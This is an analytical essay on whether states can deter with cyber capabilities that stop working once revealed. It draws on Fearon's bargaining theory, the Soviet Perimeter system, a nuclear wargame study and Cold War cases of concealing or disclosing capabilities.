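# Deterrence with secret cyber and AI capabilities

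## Why a deterrent has to be known

A threat can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it and believes it. But some military capabilities, especially intrusions into an opponent's computer systems, stop working once the opponent learns enough to counter them. Their owner therefore has to choose between revealing them to influence the opponent and keeping them secret so they still work in a war.

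In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay analyze this problem for cyber operations against nuclear forces. Their argument rests on older ideas about deterrence and why states fight.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect that it would either fail (deterrence by denial) or suffer too much in return (deterrence by punishment). A minefield across an invasion route works by denial, because the attacker does not expect to get through. Long-range nuclear missiles work mostly by punishment. They do not shield the country that owns them, but they threaten the attacker's cities with retaliation. Both kinds of deterrence depend on what the adversary expects, so a capability the adversary has never heard of cannot deter it.

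Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a state making a credible nuclear threat needs the capability to inflict the harm, the political will to risk war, and a way to communicate both clearly. He adds that the punishment must follow if, and only if, the adversary crosses the line. If it might come anyway, the adversary gains nothing by holding back.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

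Communication matters this much because of a puzzle about war that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war is costly for everyone in it, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war ends in. A rational explanation of war therefore has to show why they could not agree.

Some invented numbers illustrate the point. A challenger and a defender dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each of them: half of 100, less 10. The challenger will accept no less than 40, and the defender, which also expects 40 from a war, will concede no more than 60. Any split that gives the challenger between 40 and 60 beats war for both. (Fearon's own example has the same prize and odds but a cost of $20 a side,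 so his range runs from $30 to $70.)

The range is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs of war, because the room for a bargain comes entirely from the value that fighting would destroy. In Fearon's notation, the prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, so the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The result requires a prize that the sides can divide, or make up for with payments elsewhere, and leaders who do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Both sides must also recognise that there is some true chance of victory, even if they disagree about what it is.

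This disagreement can rule out a bargain. If both sides are certain of winning, each expects 90 from a war, and no division of 100 gives 90 to both. As the two sides grow more optimistic, the range of bargains both would accept narrows. With these costs, it disappears once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent.

Rational leaders can end up with such estimates when each knows something about their own state's forces or resolve that the other does not, which Fearon calls private information. They could in principle share this information, but each state wants a good deal as well as peace, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or sometimes to hide it when revealing it would help the other side prepare. Because a weak state would make the same boast as a strong one, an announcement that requires no sacrifice has no effect in Fearon's model: the challenger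 makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. States learn about each other from acts that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take, such as building weapons, mobilising troops or stationing them abroad, though some of those acts themselves raise the risk of war. A state that cannot tell how strong its opponent is faces what Powell (2006) calls a risk-return trade-off: a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the state making it.

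Fearon distinguished this from another cause of war, the commitment problem, in which both sides may know everything that matters but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

Fearon's most relevant example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. He based this on information the Russians lacked: good intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia and first-hand knowledge of how a decade of reform had improved the Japanese army. Japan was willing to compromise, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions because they did not think Japan would dare to fight. Fearon thinks Japan could not simply have told them what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how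 Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. He conceded that the theory behind the concealment of capabilities still needed working out.

According to Gartzke and Lindsay, a deterrent succeeds when it gives the adversary, before any fighting, the kind of beliefs that fighting would have produced.

### The Doomsday Machine

Writers on this subject often cite a scene in *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire about an accidental nuclear war. An American general named Ripper has sent his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without authority. President Muffley lets the Soviet ambassador into the War Room and telephones the Soviet Premier. After speaking with the Premier, the ambassador announces that his country has a Doomsday Machine, a set of buried hydrogen bombs whose fallout would leave the surface of the earth dead within ten months. Computers will detonate the bombs without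 a human decision, either under programmed circumstances or if anyone tries to disarm the machine.

General Turgidson, one of the President's military advisers, calls this "an obvious commie trick", but Dr. Strangelove, the director of weapons research, takes it seriously and explains why the machine has to be automatic. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009) spells out the reasoning for teachers who show the film in class. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by striking back, so its threat to do so is hard to believe. A machine makes the threat believable again by leaving nobody a choice. The Soviets in the film therefore have the capability and a substitute for the will, but they have kept the machine secret. Strangelove shouts at the ambassador that the "whole point" of the machine is lost "if you keep it a secret",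 and asks why they did not tell the world. The Premier, who loves surprises, had planned to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday.

Strangelove complains that an unknown threat cannot deter. Turgidson's suspicion raises a separate difficulty, which is that a threat may not be believed even after it is disclosed. The ambassador describes the machine in detail, but at a moment when the Soviets would have every reason to invent one, and Turgidson dismisses the ambassador's account. Turgidson's doubts fade only after Strangelove, whom the Americans trust, confirms that even the smallest nuclear power could build such a machine. Soon he wishes the United States had one. If the Soviets had announced the machine a week earlier, they would have met Strangelove's objection but might still not have convinced Turgidson.

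The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* is an imperfect example of deterrence. Ripper is deranged, and it is far from clear that any announcement would have stopped him, though one might have led Washington to keep tighter control of its base commanders. The more important limit, as Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, is that the machine did not need secrecy to work. It would have destroyed the world just as reliably after the planned announcement at the Party Congress as before. Secrecy undermined deterrence and gained the Soviets nothing except surprise, and they could have fixed the mistake by announcing the machine and providing evidence that it existed.

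Many real weapons, such as tanks and missiles, still work after an enemy learns of them. Green and Long reserve the term *clandestine capability* for something that depends on secrecy to work and may not work at all once the adversary knows about it. The film shows that keeping a weapon secret prevents it from deterring anyone, but it doesn't cover the harder case of a weapon that needs secrecy. If the Soviets had built such a weapon, they could have answered Strangelove's question by saying that telling the world would have disarmed them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019) asks when states reveal such a capability anyway.

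### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system loosely resembling the Doomsday Machine and kept it secret. It was named Perimeter and informally called the Dead Hand. The public learned of it from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who corroborated key details.

By Blair's account, the system worked in stages. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would activate it by sending a message containing part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles to a radio station near Moscow. This alone would not launch anything. If the station's instruments then detected both a loss of communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the system would generate a launch order and radio it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over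 the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below would launch without any help from their crews.

The sources disagree on whether the officers operating Perimeter had a decision to make. Blair writes that a small team at the station carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. David E. Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, described Perimeter in West Hawaii Today (2012) as partially automatic, with a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker who might have to decide whether to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts their number at three. RAND, an American research institute, describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which fits either version. Blair and Hoffman both drew on Valery Yarynich,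 the Soviet colonel who perfected Perimeter, so their accounts are not fully independent. The safest reading is that leaders gave their permission in advance and machines transmitted the order. It is less certain whether the officers in between could have refused, but none of these accounts describes a device that goes off entirely by itself, as Kubrick's does.

On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an unremarkable test. It was a rehearsal of Perimeter, in which the first missile, a command rocket, relayed the launch order to the second. The Americans had watched the deterrent operate from start to finish but apparently had not recognised it. The system went on combat duty the next year. When Blair described it in 1993, specialists thought his account unlikely but by no means impossible, according to The Independent.

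Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy had been utter stupidity, since a retaliation system deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. He was surely right that the system's existence should not have been secret. An American planner who hoped to win a war by killing the Soviet leadership first would have wanted to know that the missiles might be launched anyway, and he could not have worked out from that fact how to stop them. But the location of the radio station and its antennas was worth hiding.

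### Why nuclear arsenals can go on parade

The Soviet leadership did not make this mistake with the missiles themselves. It drove them through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and the press, and it let satellites observe its missile and submarine bases. This was odd behaviour for such a secretive state, and Gartzke and Lindsay explain it by a property of the weapons. Most military power shrinks with disclosure, because an enemy who knows the war plan, or what a weapon can do and where it is, can prepare for it. Knowing about a nuclear missile helps an enemy far less, because it is all but impossible to intercept every warhead, even with modern missile defences, and a single one that gets through can destroy a capital. Nuclear forces are, in Gartzke and Lindsay's phrase, robust to revelation, meaning that they keep most of their power after the adversary learns of them.

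So a nuclear state gives up little by showing its arsenal and gains a good deal. In the earlier illustration, the arsenal would push the cost of war far above 10, and because both sides can see it, they are less likely to form the conflicting estimates that close the bargaining range. Gartzke and Lindsay credit this openness with part of the peace between the superpowers. But displaying weapons could not show how much risk a government would run, and that uncertainty made the crises over Berlin and Cuba dangerous even though each side knew well enough what the other could do.

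A state cannot safely reveal everything about its nuclear forces. It wants rivals to know that it has submarines armed with nuclear missiles, but it wants to keep their locations secret because an enemy that can find a submarine can sink it. Missiles on mobile launchers also depend on concealment.

The ability to find the submarines is even more fragile. Green and Long recount that the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines during the 1960s, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter boats. The tracking gave it a large military advantage but had no deterrent value, since the Soviets did not know they had anything to fear. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to win back even part of what it had lost. Offensive cyber operations are much more like the tracking than the missiles,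 and Gartzke and Lindsay call the resulting dilemma the cyber commitment problem.

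## Why revealing a cyber capability can destroy it

In *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), published a year before *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay disputed the common belief that the internet favours attackers. An offensive cyber operation is an intrusion into an adversary's computer systems to spy on, disrupt or damage them. The article explains that intruders must rely on deception because they can't force their way in. They pose as legitimate users, exploit unnoticed flaws, or trick an employee into handing over a password. Gartzke and Lindsay thought people had mistaken the ease of deceiving someone online for the ease of attacking them.

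Attackers who depend on deception often do less damage than they could in a complex, well-watched network, because exposure can end the operation and invite retaliation. Defenders can also use deception, for instance by setting up honeypots, decoy systems that lure intruders and record what they do.

### The cyber commitment problem

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* builds an argument about threats on the premise that cyber operations exploit weaknesses the target could fix if it knew about them. Gartzke and Lindsay's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and came to light in 2010. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. They also cite the market for zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. At the time, a zero-day sold for hundreds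 of thousands of dollars on the grey market and was worth almost nothing once it became public.

A target that can fix a flaw may still be slow to do it. Healey (2026) reports in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* that organisations take an average of 243 days to patch, while attackers start exploiting a newly reported flaw within 2.6 days. A nuclear command that had just received a specific threat would presumably act faster, but some weaknesses are hard to fix quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay concede that an attacker might have hidden wirelessly activated implants in hard-to-reach hardware, or have several routes into the same system, so that closing one leaves the others open. Revealing a capability therefore destroys it only when the target can find and fix the weakness before the attacker would use it.

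The next premise is that a cyber threat detailed enough to convince the target also gives the target enough information to defeat it. A state that wants to prove it can switch off a radar network has to show that it is inside the network, and the defenders then know where to look. Other secret operations don't have this drawback. Gartzke and Lindsay mention President Nixon's undeclared bombing of Cambodia, which could send a private signal because learning about the air strikes did not stop them. Ransomware is a partial exception among cyber operations. The criminals announce themselves only after they have locked the victim's files, when patching the flaw won't unlock them. The victim may then pay if the ransom costs less than investigating or reinstalling everything.

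Keeping a threat vague can help an attacker protect a cyber capability, but the target then cannot tell the threat from a bluff, because anyone can hint at secret cyber weapons. Nuclear threats are often vague too, but the target can see the missiles. Gartzke and Lindsay think that when American officials promised to answer cyber attacks "at a time and place of our choosing", the promise was credible because of the rest of American power, which loses much less of its value when disclosed than cyber capabilities do.

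Reputation helps a little. The exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, probably made other states warier of the United States. But American officials wanted neither disclosure, and the leaks ruined methods the NSA had spent years developing. A reputation may discourage challenges in general, but it cannot show an opponent in a particular crisis that someone else controls its network.

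A state cannot disclose a cyber advantage without losing it, because the target cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. This is the cyber commitment problem. Conventional forces face a milder version. In 1941, Japan could not have threatened the United States with its plan to attack Pearl Harbor, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet and could not credibly have promised otherwise. The problem is extreme for cyber operations, and Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that they are much better suited to "winning", which includes successful spying and sabotage as well as victory in battle, than to "warning".

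### What disclosure costs

The earlier example, with a prize of 100, even odds and a war that costs each side 10, shows how large this problem can be. The numbers are again invented. Suppose the challenger has secretly broken into the defender's air-defence network and raised its own chance of winning to 0.8. Fighting is now worth 70 to the challenger, so it wants at least 70. The defender does not know about the break-in and will still concede at most 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. If the defender knew about the break-in but could do nothing about it, it would concede up to 90, and the two sides could settle anywhere between 70 and 90.

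But once the capability is disclosed, the defender can patch against it. Suppose this cuts the challenger's chance of winning to 0.65. Settlements then range from 55 to 75. The challenger could have had 70 by attacking in secret, so only a settlement of 70 or more would be at least as good. If patching brought the odds back to even, the range would return to 40–60, and every settlement in it would be worse for the challenger than a secret attack.

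In general, let *p*<sub>s</sub> be the challenger's chance of winning with its secret intact and *p*<sub>d</sub> its chance after disclosure and countermeasures, with war costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> measured as shares of the prize. The informed defender concedes at most *p*<sub>d</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The challenger insists on at least *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, the value of fighting in secret. A settlement that satisfies both exists only if

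*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>d</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

A deal is possible only if the chance of winning lost to countermeasures is no more than the two sides' combined war costs divided by the value of the prize. Here the limit is 0.20, so a loss of 0.15 leaves room for a deal but a loss of 0.30 does not.

Even when such a deal exists, the challenger may not get it. Once it has disclosed the intrusion and the defender has patched, the challenger's alternative is a war worth 55 to it, so the defender has little reason to concede 70. Splitting the new range evenly gives the challenger 65, less than the 70 it could have expected from a surprise attack. To get 70, it needs to capture three-quarters of the range (in general, the lost chance of winning divided by the combined costs of war). The defender could promise 70 beforehand, but it would be tempted to break the promise once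 its network was secure.

### When the target is a nuclear arsenal

The condition is easier to meet when war would be more destructive, so a hidden intrusion should be safest in a nuclear crisis, unless the attacker believes the intrusion would spare it most of the destruction. An intrusion into nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use) may create that belief. An intruder might blind early-warning sensors, block a launch order, insert a false one or interfere with the missiles' guidance, which could cripple an arsenal without destroying each weapon in it.

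It is hard to know how feasible any of this is. Faulty components and a training tape loaded into a live system by mistake have caused false warnings of attack at the North American air defence command. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that an attacker could in principle cause such errors deliberately. Lindsay also points to reports that Israel used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during a 2007 raid, and that the United States may have tampered with North Korean missile systems. Neither case involved an attack on a working nuclear command system, and Lindsay stresses how difficult it would be to gain covert control of one.

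An attacker that managed it anyway would know in a crisis that it did not need to back down. The victim, unaware that it had lost its deterrent, would expect the attacker to back down and so would raise the stakes further than if it knew the truth. The attacker could not correct this mistake without giving up its advantage. Allies could make the crisis worse. A state protected by the victim's nuclear weapons might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the attacker's allies might be alarmed by what looked to them like recklessness.

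Gartzke and Lindsay classify the possible outcomes by whether an intrusion has succeeded, whether the target detects one and whether the target can fix the problem.

| | No successful intrusion | Successful intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence | War |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot fix it | Bluff (or use-lose) | Coercion (or use-lose) |
| Target detects an intrusion and fixes it | Spiral | Spiral |

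If nobody has broken in and the target suspects nothing, both sides see the nuclear balance the same way and deterrence holds. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest this may describe the United States and Russia, since each defends its networks well enough to make an intrusion risky. They are not very confident of this, because the United States had planned to disrupt Soviet command under a program called CANOPY WING.

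If the target does not detect an intrusion, the result is what they label "war," meaning a greater risk of war. Their example is the United States and North Korea. North Korea might go to the brink, believing that its weapons will force Washington to give way. Its small arsenal makes an intrusion more tempting because the United States would have a better chance of destroying most of it. An intrusion meant to prepare for the failure of deterrence would make that failure more likely.

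If the target finds an intrusion but cannot remove it in time, it learns that its position is worse than it thought, and the attacker may be able to coerce it. Implants that are hard to remove and multiple routes into the network matter most in this situation. The opportunity is brief, and the target can repudiate any concessions once it has repaired its networks. Gartzke and Lindsay think the attacker would need to back the threat with visible military forces before the opportunity passed. A target might also wrongly conclude, through its own error or an adversary's trick, that it has been hacked and cannot fix the problem, which would give the adversary the same leverage from a bluff.

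A target that finds and removes a real intrusion restores the old balance, but it also gets evidence of its adversary's intentions. Intruders who only spy use many of the same methods as intruders preparing to disable a network, so the target may well assume that its adversary was preparing an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this to start a spiral of hostility. A false alarm can start the same spiral if the target believes it has removed a real intrusion.

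"Use-lose" appears beside both coercion and bluff because a target that fears losing its weapons may launch them while it still can. Most earlier writers on the subject focused on this danger. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that it is real, but argue that a government can also decide to compromise when it learns that the balance of power is worse for it than it thought. They worry more about a victim that hasn't learned this and so has no reason to be cautious.

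All of this is deduction. Gartzke and Lindsay did not test the table against real crises, and they left out domestic politics and the psychology of leaders.

### Wargames with a secret exploit

There are no known cases to test it on either, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame. Its 580 players formed 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Just over half were senior professionals, and roughly one in six had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

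The researchers randomly gave teams an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command and control, a vulnerability in their own, both, or neither. Teams with the exploit read that it had a high probability of success and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the vulnerability read almost the same words about an exploit that the neighbour held.

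| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 82 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that also had the vulnerability. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on its command system, and 19 of those 39 teams combined it with other kinds of attack.

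The vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it restrained their use of nuclear weapons, and no team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as a reason to use them. This counts against the simplest version of "use it or lose it". But some vulnerable teams protected their deterrent by letting junior commanders launch, and others went further than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter by fully automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this.

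Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence for the aggressive use of the exploit. But the teams that had it were briefed that it had a high probability of success, so relying on it was not foolish. Better evidence of overconfidence is that over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their second-scenario plans anyway.

Some of the plans faced the cyber commitment problem. One team wanted to keep its attack "undercover" but use it "to show we can defend ourselves". Another planned to attack the command system, tell the neighbour and give it three hours to withdraw, which is an attempt to coerce it during a brief advantage.

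The game tested how attackers and informed victims behave. It cannot settle whether Gartzke and Lindsay are right about victims who don't know they are vulnerable, because every vulnerable team knew. The teams also had no live opponent who could call a bluff or retaliate. Nuclear use was so rare that the percentages for it depend on a handful of teams, but the evidence for a difference in the use of cyber attacks is much stronger.

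The exploit was also unusually powerful. Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose a worst case, and say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a very centralised command system with few backups. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) develops this point and criticises much of the earlier literature for relying on unfounded hypotheses about what hackers can do. She argues that a network with a few large hubs encourages deliberate escalation because it gives an attacker confidence that one intrusion will have lasting effects. Many redundant connections reduce that confidence, but they can also make the network so complicated that its owner doesn't understand its weaknesses. This raises the risk of an accident, especially where nuclear and conventional systems share equipment.

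### Stuxnet as secret diplomacy

Lindsay initially analysed Stuxnet as a case of cyber warfare but has since changed his mind. *Age of Deception* (Lindsay 2025) treats cyber operations as a form of "secret statecraft", the organised use of deception for strategic advantage, and argues that their success depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. As Healey summarises the book, Stuxnet gave the United States an option between going to war and doing nothing, helped dissuade Israel from starting a preventive war against Iran, and encouraged Iran to negotiate.

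If this is right, a secret capability can have political effects before anyone reveals it to the target. Israel was a partner in the operation and had no reason to warn Iran, so the United States could influence Israel without giving Iran the chance to patch. The cyber commitment problem still applies between the attacker and the target. The effect on Iran is harder to explain, unless the damage to its enrichment program made negotiation more attractive without any threat.

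Healey finds the account of Stuxnet convincing but thinks Lindsay stretches the theory too far by applying it to all of cybersecurity. The book's four main cases are all about sophisticated state intelligence services, and it says very little about ransomware. Healey also rejects Lindsay's view that technology gives neither attackers nor defenders a general advantage. Defenders have become much quicker at finding intruders. The average breach took 416 days to discover in 2011, but by 2025 defenders found about 62 percent of breaches within 30 days. However, the fastest quarter of attackers in 2025 removed data within 72 minutes.

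Criminals also have much less to lose from exposure. Ransomware gangs extorted $602 million from more than 1,800 victims in 2021 and $1.1 billion the following year, even though their attacks were not secret. They can take a publicly known flaw and look for someone who hasn't patched it. A state that has spent years getting into one nuclear command system cannot switch to an easier target, and Healey accepts Lindsay's conclusions for operations of that kind.

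## Ways to reveal a capability without losing it

A state that has broken into a rival's network can hide the breach, claim the ability without proving it, or demonstrate it, but each option has drawbacks.

Concealing a capability preserves it but gives up its deterrent effect, and may make the rival bolder. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Lewis (1989) pointed out that the better the United States hid its best weapons, the more the Soviets might overrate their own chances in a war. Secrecy also hampers the government that keeps the secret. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which most players lack clearance for the most sensitive programs. The organisers ask them to trust that these capabilities exist and will work, and one American wargamer called the result "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article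 Review 145*, adds that if a force never practises with a secret weapon under realistic conditions, the weapon may perform badly in a war or not work at all.

A claim without proof is easy to make, so the target has little reason to believe it. Gartzke, writing in Lawfare, notes that a government that gave in to unverified cyber threats would invite many more false ones. A demonstration makes the claim believable, but it may show the target what to fix.

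### When disclosure makes sense

Most scholars had concluded that states would rarely reveal clandestine capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that this is too strong, at least for long peacetime rivalries. They think a state should consider how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. Long explained on the podcast of *International Security*, which published the paper, that a capability is best suited to disclosure when the state has other ways to do the same job and the adversary would need a long time to fix the weakness it exploits (2021). A state should keep a capability secret if it is unique and the adversary could easily counter it. The choice is harder when a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter.

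Both tests fit the inequality in the previous section, which allows a deal only if disclosure doesn't reduce the owner's chance of winning by too much. The loss is small if the owner has a substitute, or if the adversary can't respond before the capability would matter.

Green and Long's Cold War cases look like this:

| American capability | Hard to replace? | Easy for the Soviets to counter? | Choice |
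|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY WING | Yes | Yes | Conceal |
| Submarine tracking, 1960s | Yes | Yes | Conceal |
| Submarine tracking, 1980s | Unclear | No | Reveal |
| Flight 007 intercepts | No | No | Reveal |

CANOPY WING was an alleged electronic warfare program of the early 1980s, meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The expected advantage in a war was large, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, so there was a strong case for hiding it. But outsiders' knowledge of the program comes from East German intelligence, which suggests the Soviet side found out anyway. Green and Long think the Soviets may have repaired their nuclear command systems in the mid-1980s.

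Submarine tracking is more informative, because the American choice changed over time. In the 1960s American officials hid it because they feared countermeasures, and it also gave them a warning of Soviet preparations for major war that they could not easily get elsewhere. After John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy betrayed the secret, the Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. (Holmes notes that they had long preferred a defensive posture and that the new missiles let them indulge it, so the leak may not explain the whole retreat.)

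By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find the submarines, and this time its admirals talked about it in public, including before Congress. Long says they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they learned a lot about the tracking. A former policymaker told him and Green that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial power, and that it was too high to climb. The rival and the type of capability were the same in both periods but the expected response was different, which is decent evidence that the expected response matters. The case is weaker evidence about uniqueness, since Long doesn't say that tracking had become easier to replace. He thinks the disclosure was "fairly effective", but that is a judgement about Soviet thinking, which this case alone can't confirm.

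In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air-defence forces were powerful enough to resist an overhaul. The release was a propaganda victory for the administration, but it had no obvious deterrent effect.

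*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) proposes five largely similar criteria: how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how fast it can respond, how much effort the response will take, and how soon the owner can make its next advance. The last is a useful addition because a state that is about to replace a capability loses little by revealing the old one, even if the competitor counters it quickly.

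In *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog (2020) warn that disclosure could spread the technology. A rival may copy a capability as well as counter it, and so may countries that were not the intended audience. This complicates both tests, because an adversary that is slow to protect itself may still copy the capability quickly, and a capability that the owner can spare may be new to everyone else. A defender of disclosure could answer that diffusion is one more drawback to weigh, and that it matters less when a copy would be expensive or the owner is about to replace the capability. That answer is more convincing for submarine tracking, which required a navy and an industrial base, than for software.

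### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

Selective disclosure means revealing part of a capability, such as its effect, while hiding the rest. It challenges the premise that making a cyber threat convincing also reveals to the target how to defeat it. Holmes advises showing that a navy can hit ships from a certain distance while withholding the technical data on the missile, its sensors and its fire control.

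Green and Long's main example is stealth, which makes aircraft hard to find on radar. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while misleading them about how. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which described most of the KGB's effort to collect Western technology, so the Americans knew what the Soviets were looking for and could allegedly tailor false information to it. In 1986 an Air Force officer helped trap a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth. One of the deception's chief architects at the CIA later wrote, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon had planted misleading material on stealth aircraft and other systems.

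A 1988 CIA assessment found that the Soviets had learned enough about stealth to anticipate the threat and perhaps to focus their research, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of partial disclosure. Green and Long say only that it may have bolstered deterrence. The evidence that the secret survived is therefore stronger than the evidence that revealing part of it changed Soviet behaviour.

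It's not clear how well a state can reveal a cyber capability while hiding how it works. An air force that knows stealth aircraft exist still has to solve a hard engineering problem. But a network operator whose radar screens go blank knows which machines to inspect, and may be able to repair the flaw quickly once it is found. An attacker can hide the mechanism more easily if the effect could have had several causes, but that also makes it harder to prove that the attacker has a cyber capability at all.

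Deception can also damage a state's credibility. Mahnken suggests that the United States might hint at breakthroughs that don't exist, or show off technological dead ends so that rivals waste money on them. This could work a few times, but Lewis warned that a state running a program of disclosures must avoid a reputation as an "inveterate schemer". A rival that has been fooled once has good reason to doubt later disclosures, even when they are true.

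### Spending one exploit to advertise the rest

In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) dispute a different premise, that a state must reveal the same weapon it is threatening to use. In their scenario, a challenger privately sends the target's leaders its demands and the details of a zero-day vulnerability in the target's systems, without exploiting it. The target can patch the flaw, so the threat comes from the challenger's other capabilities.

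They think the target would learn three things from the revealed flaw. The flaw indicates how skilled the challenger is. Giving it up is a sacrifice, so it shows resolve. The choice of flaw also shows how much the challenger cares, since giving up a way to cut off a region's power is a bigger sacrifice than giving up a way to block a database. The message can also stay private, so the target can give in without public humiliation.

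The target sees only one exploit and has to infer from it that the challenger has a large arsenal. Neuman and Poznansky say that the target can be reasonably sure the remaining exploits are at least as damaging. But a challenger with only one good exploit could send the same message, and whether it would want to depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that its only exploit is worth 20 to it. It would not use up the exploit to win a concession worth 15, so a target facing a demand of that size can infer that the challenger probably has more. If the concession were worth 40, the bluff might be worth trying, and revealing an exploit would be much weaker evidence of a large arsenal. The method should therefore work best for modest demands, which is also where Neuman and Poznansky expect cyber threats to be useful, since the United States won't give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

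They acknowledge two other risks. The target may misread the message, and revealing one flaw may expose others if several operations use the same way in. They take some comfort from former CIA director Michael Hayden's remark that attackers often have to build a tool for each specific target. But if each tool is custom-built, revealing one is weaker evidence that the challenger has another for the system the target cares about most.

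### Reputation and other kinds of force

A state with a reputation for successful cyber operations, like the one the United States gained from Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks, may not need to disclose anything new. But Gartzke's Lawfare essay explains that such a reputation has limited value, because past harm supports a threat of future harm only if it is a good guide to how well the next attack will work. Past performance is a good guide for infantry brigades and bombers, but a cyber operation that succeeded against last year's software may be a poor guide to how well one will work against this year's.

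Lewis described a more modest use of reputation. If the United States occasionally surprised the Soviets with a capability they had missed, Soviet leaders might come to distrust their own staff's estimates and become more cautious in general. The United States would not have to prove that any particular secret weapon existed, but it would have to produce real surprises. Lewis thought planners would find it hard to weigh the drawbacks of doing so against such an uncertain benefit.

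A state can also keep its cyber capabilities secret and threaten the target with something else, such as air strikes or sanctions. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described a similar approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This is probably the most practical of these methods, and Gartzke and Lindsay's argument already leads in this direction. But it doesn't help in their most dangerous case, because a nuclear state can see its opponent's bombers and still not know about a hidden intrusion into its own command system.

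### Whether to wait for a crisis

The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued for saving surprises until the stakes are high. Jensen and colleagues (2024) write in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that he saw little use in revealing new military capabilities in peacetime because their value lay in their effect in war.

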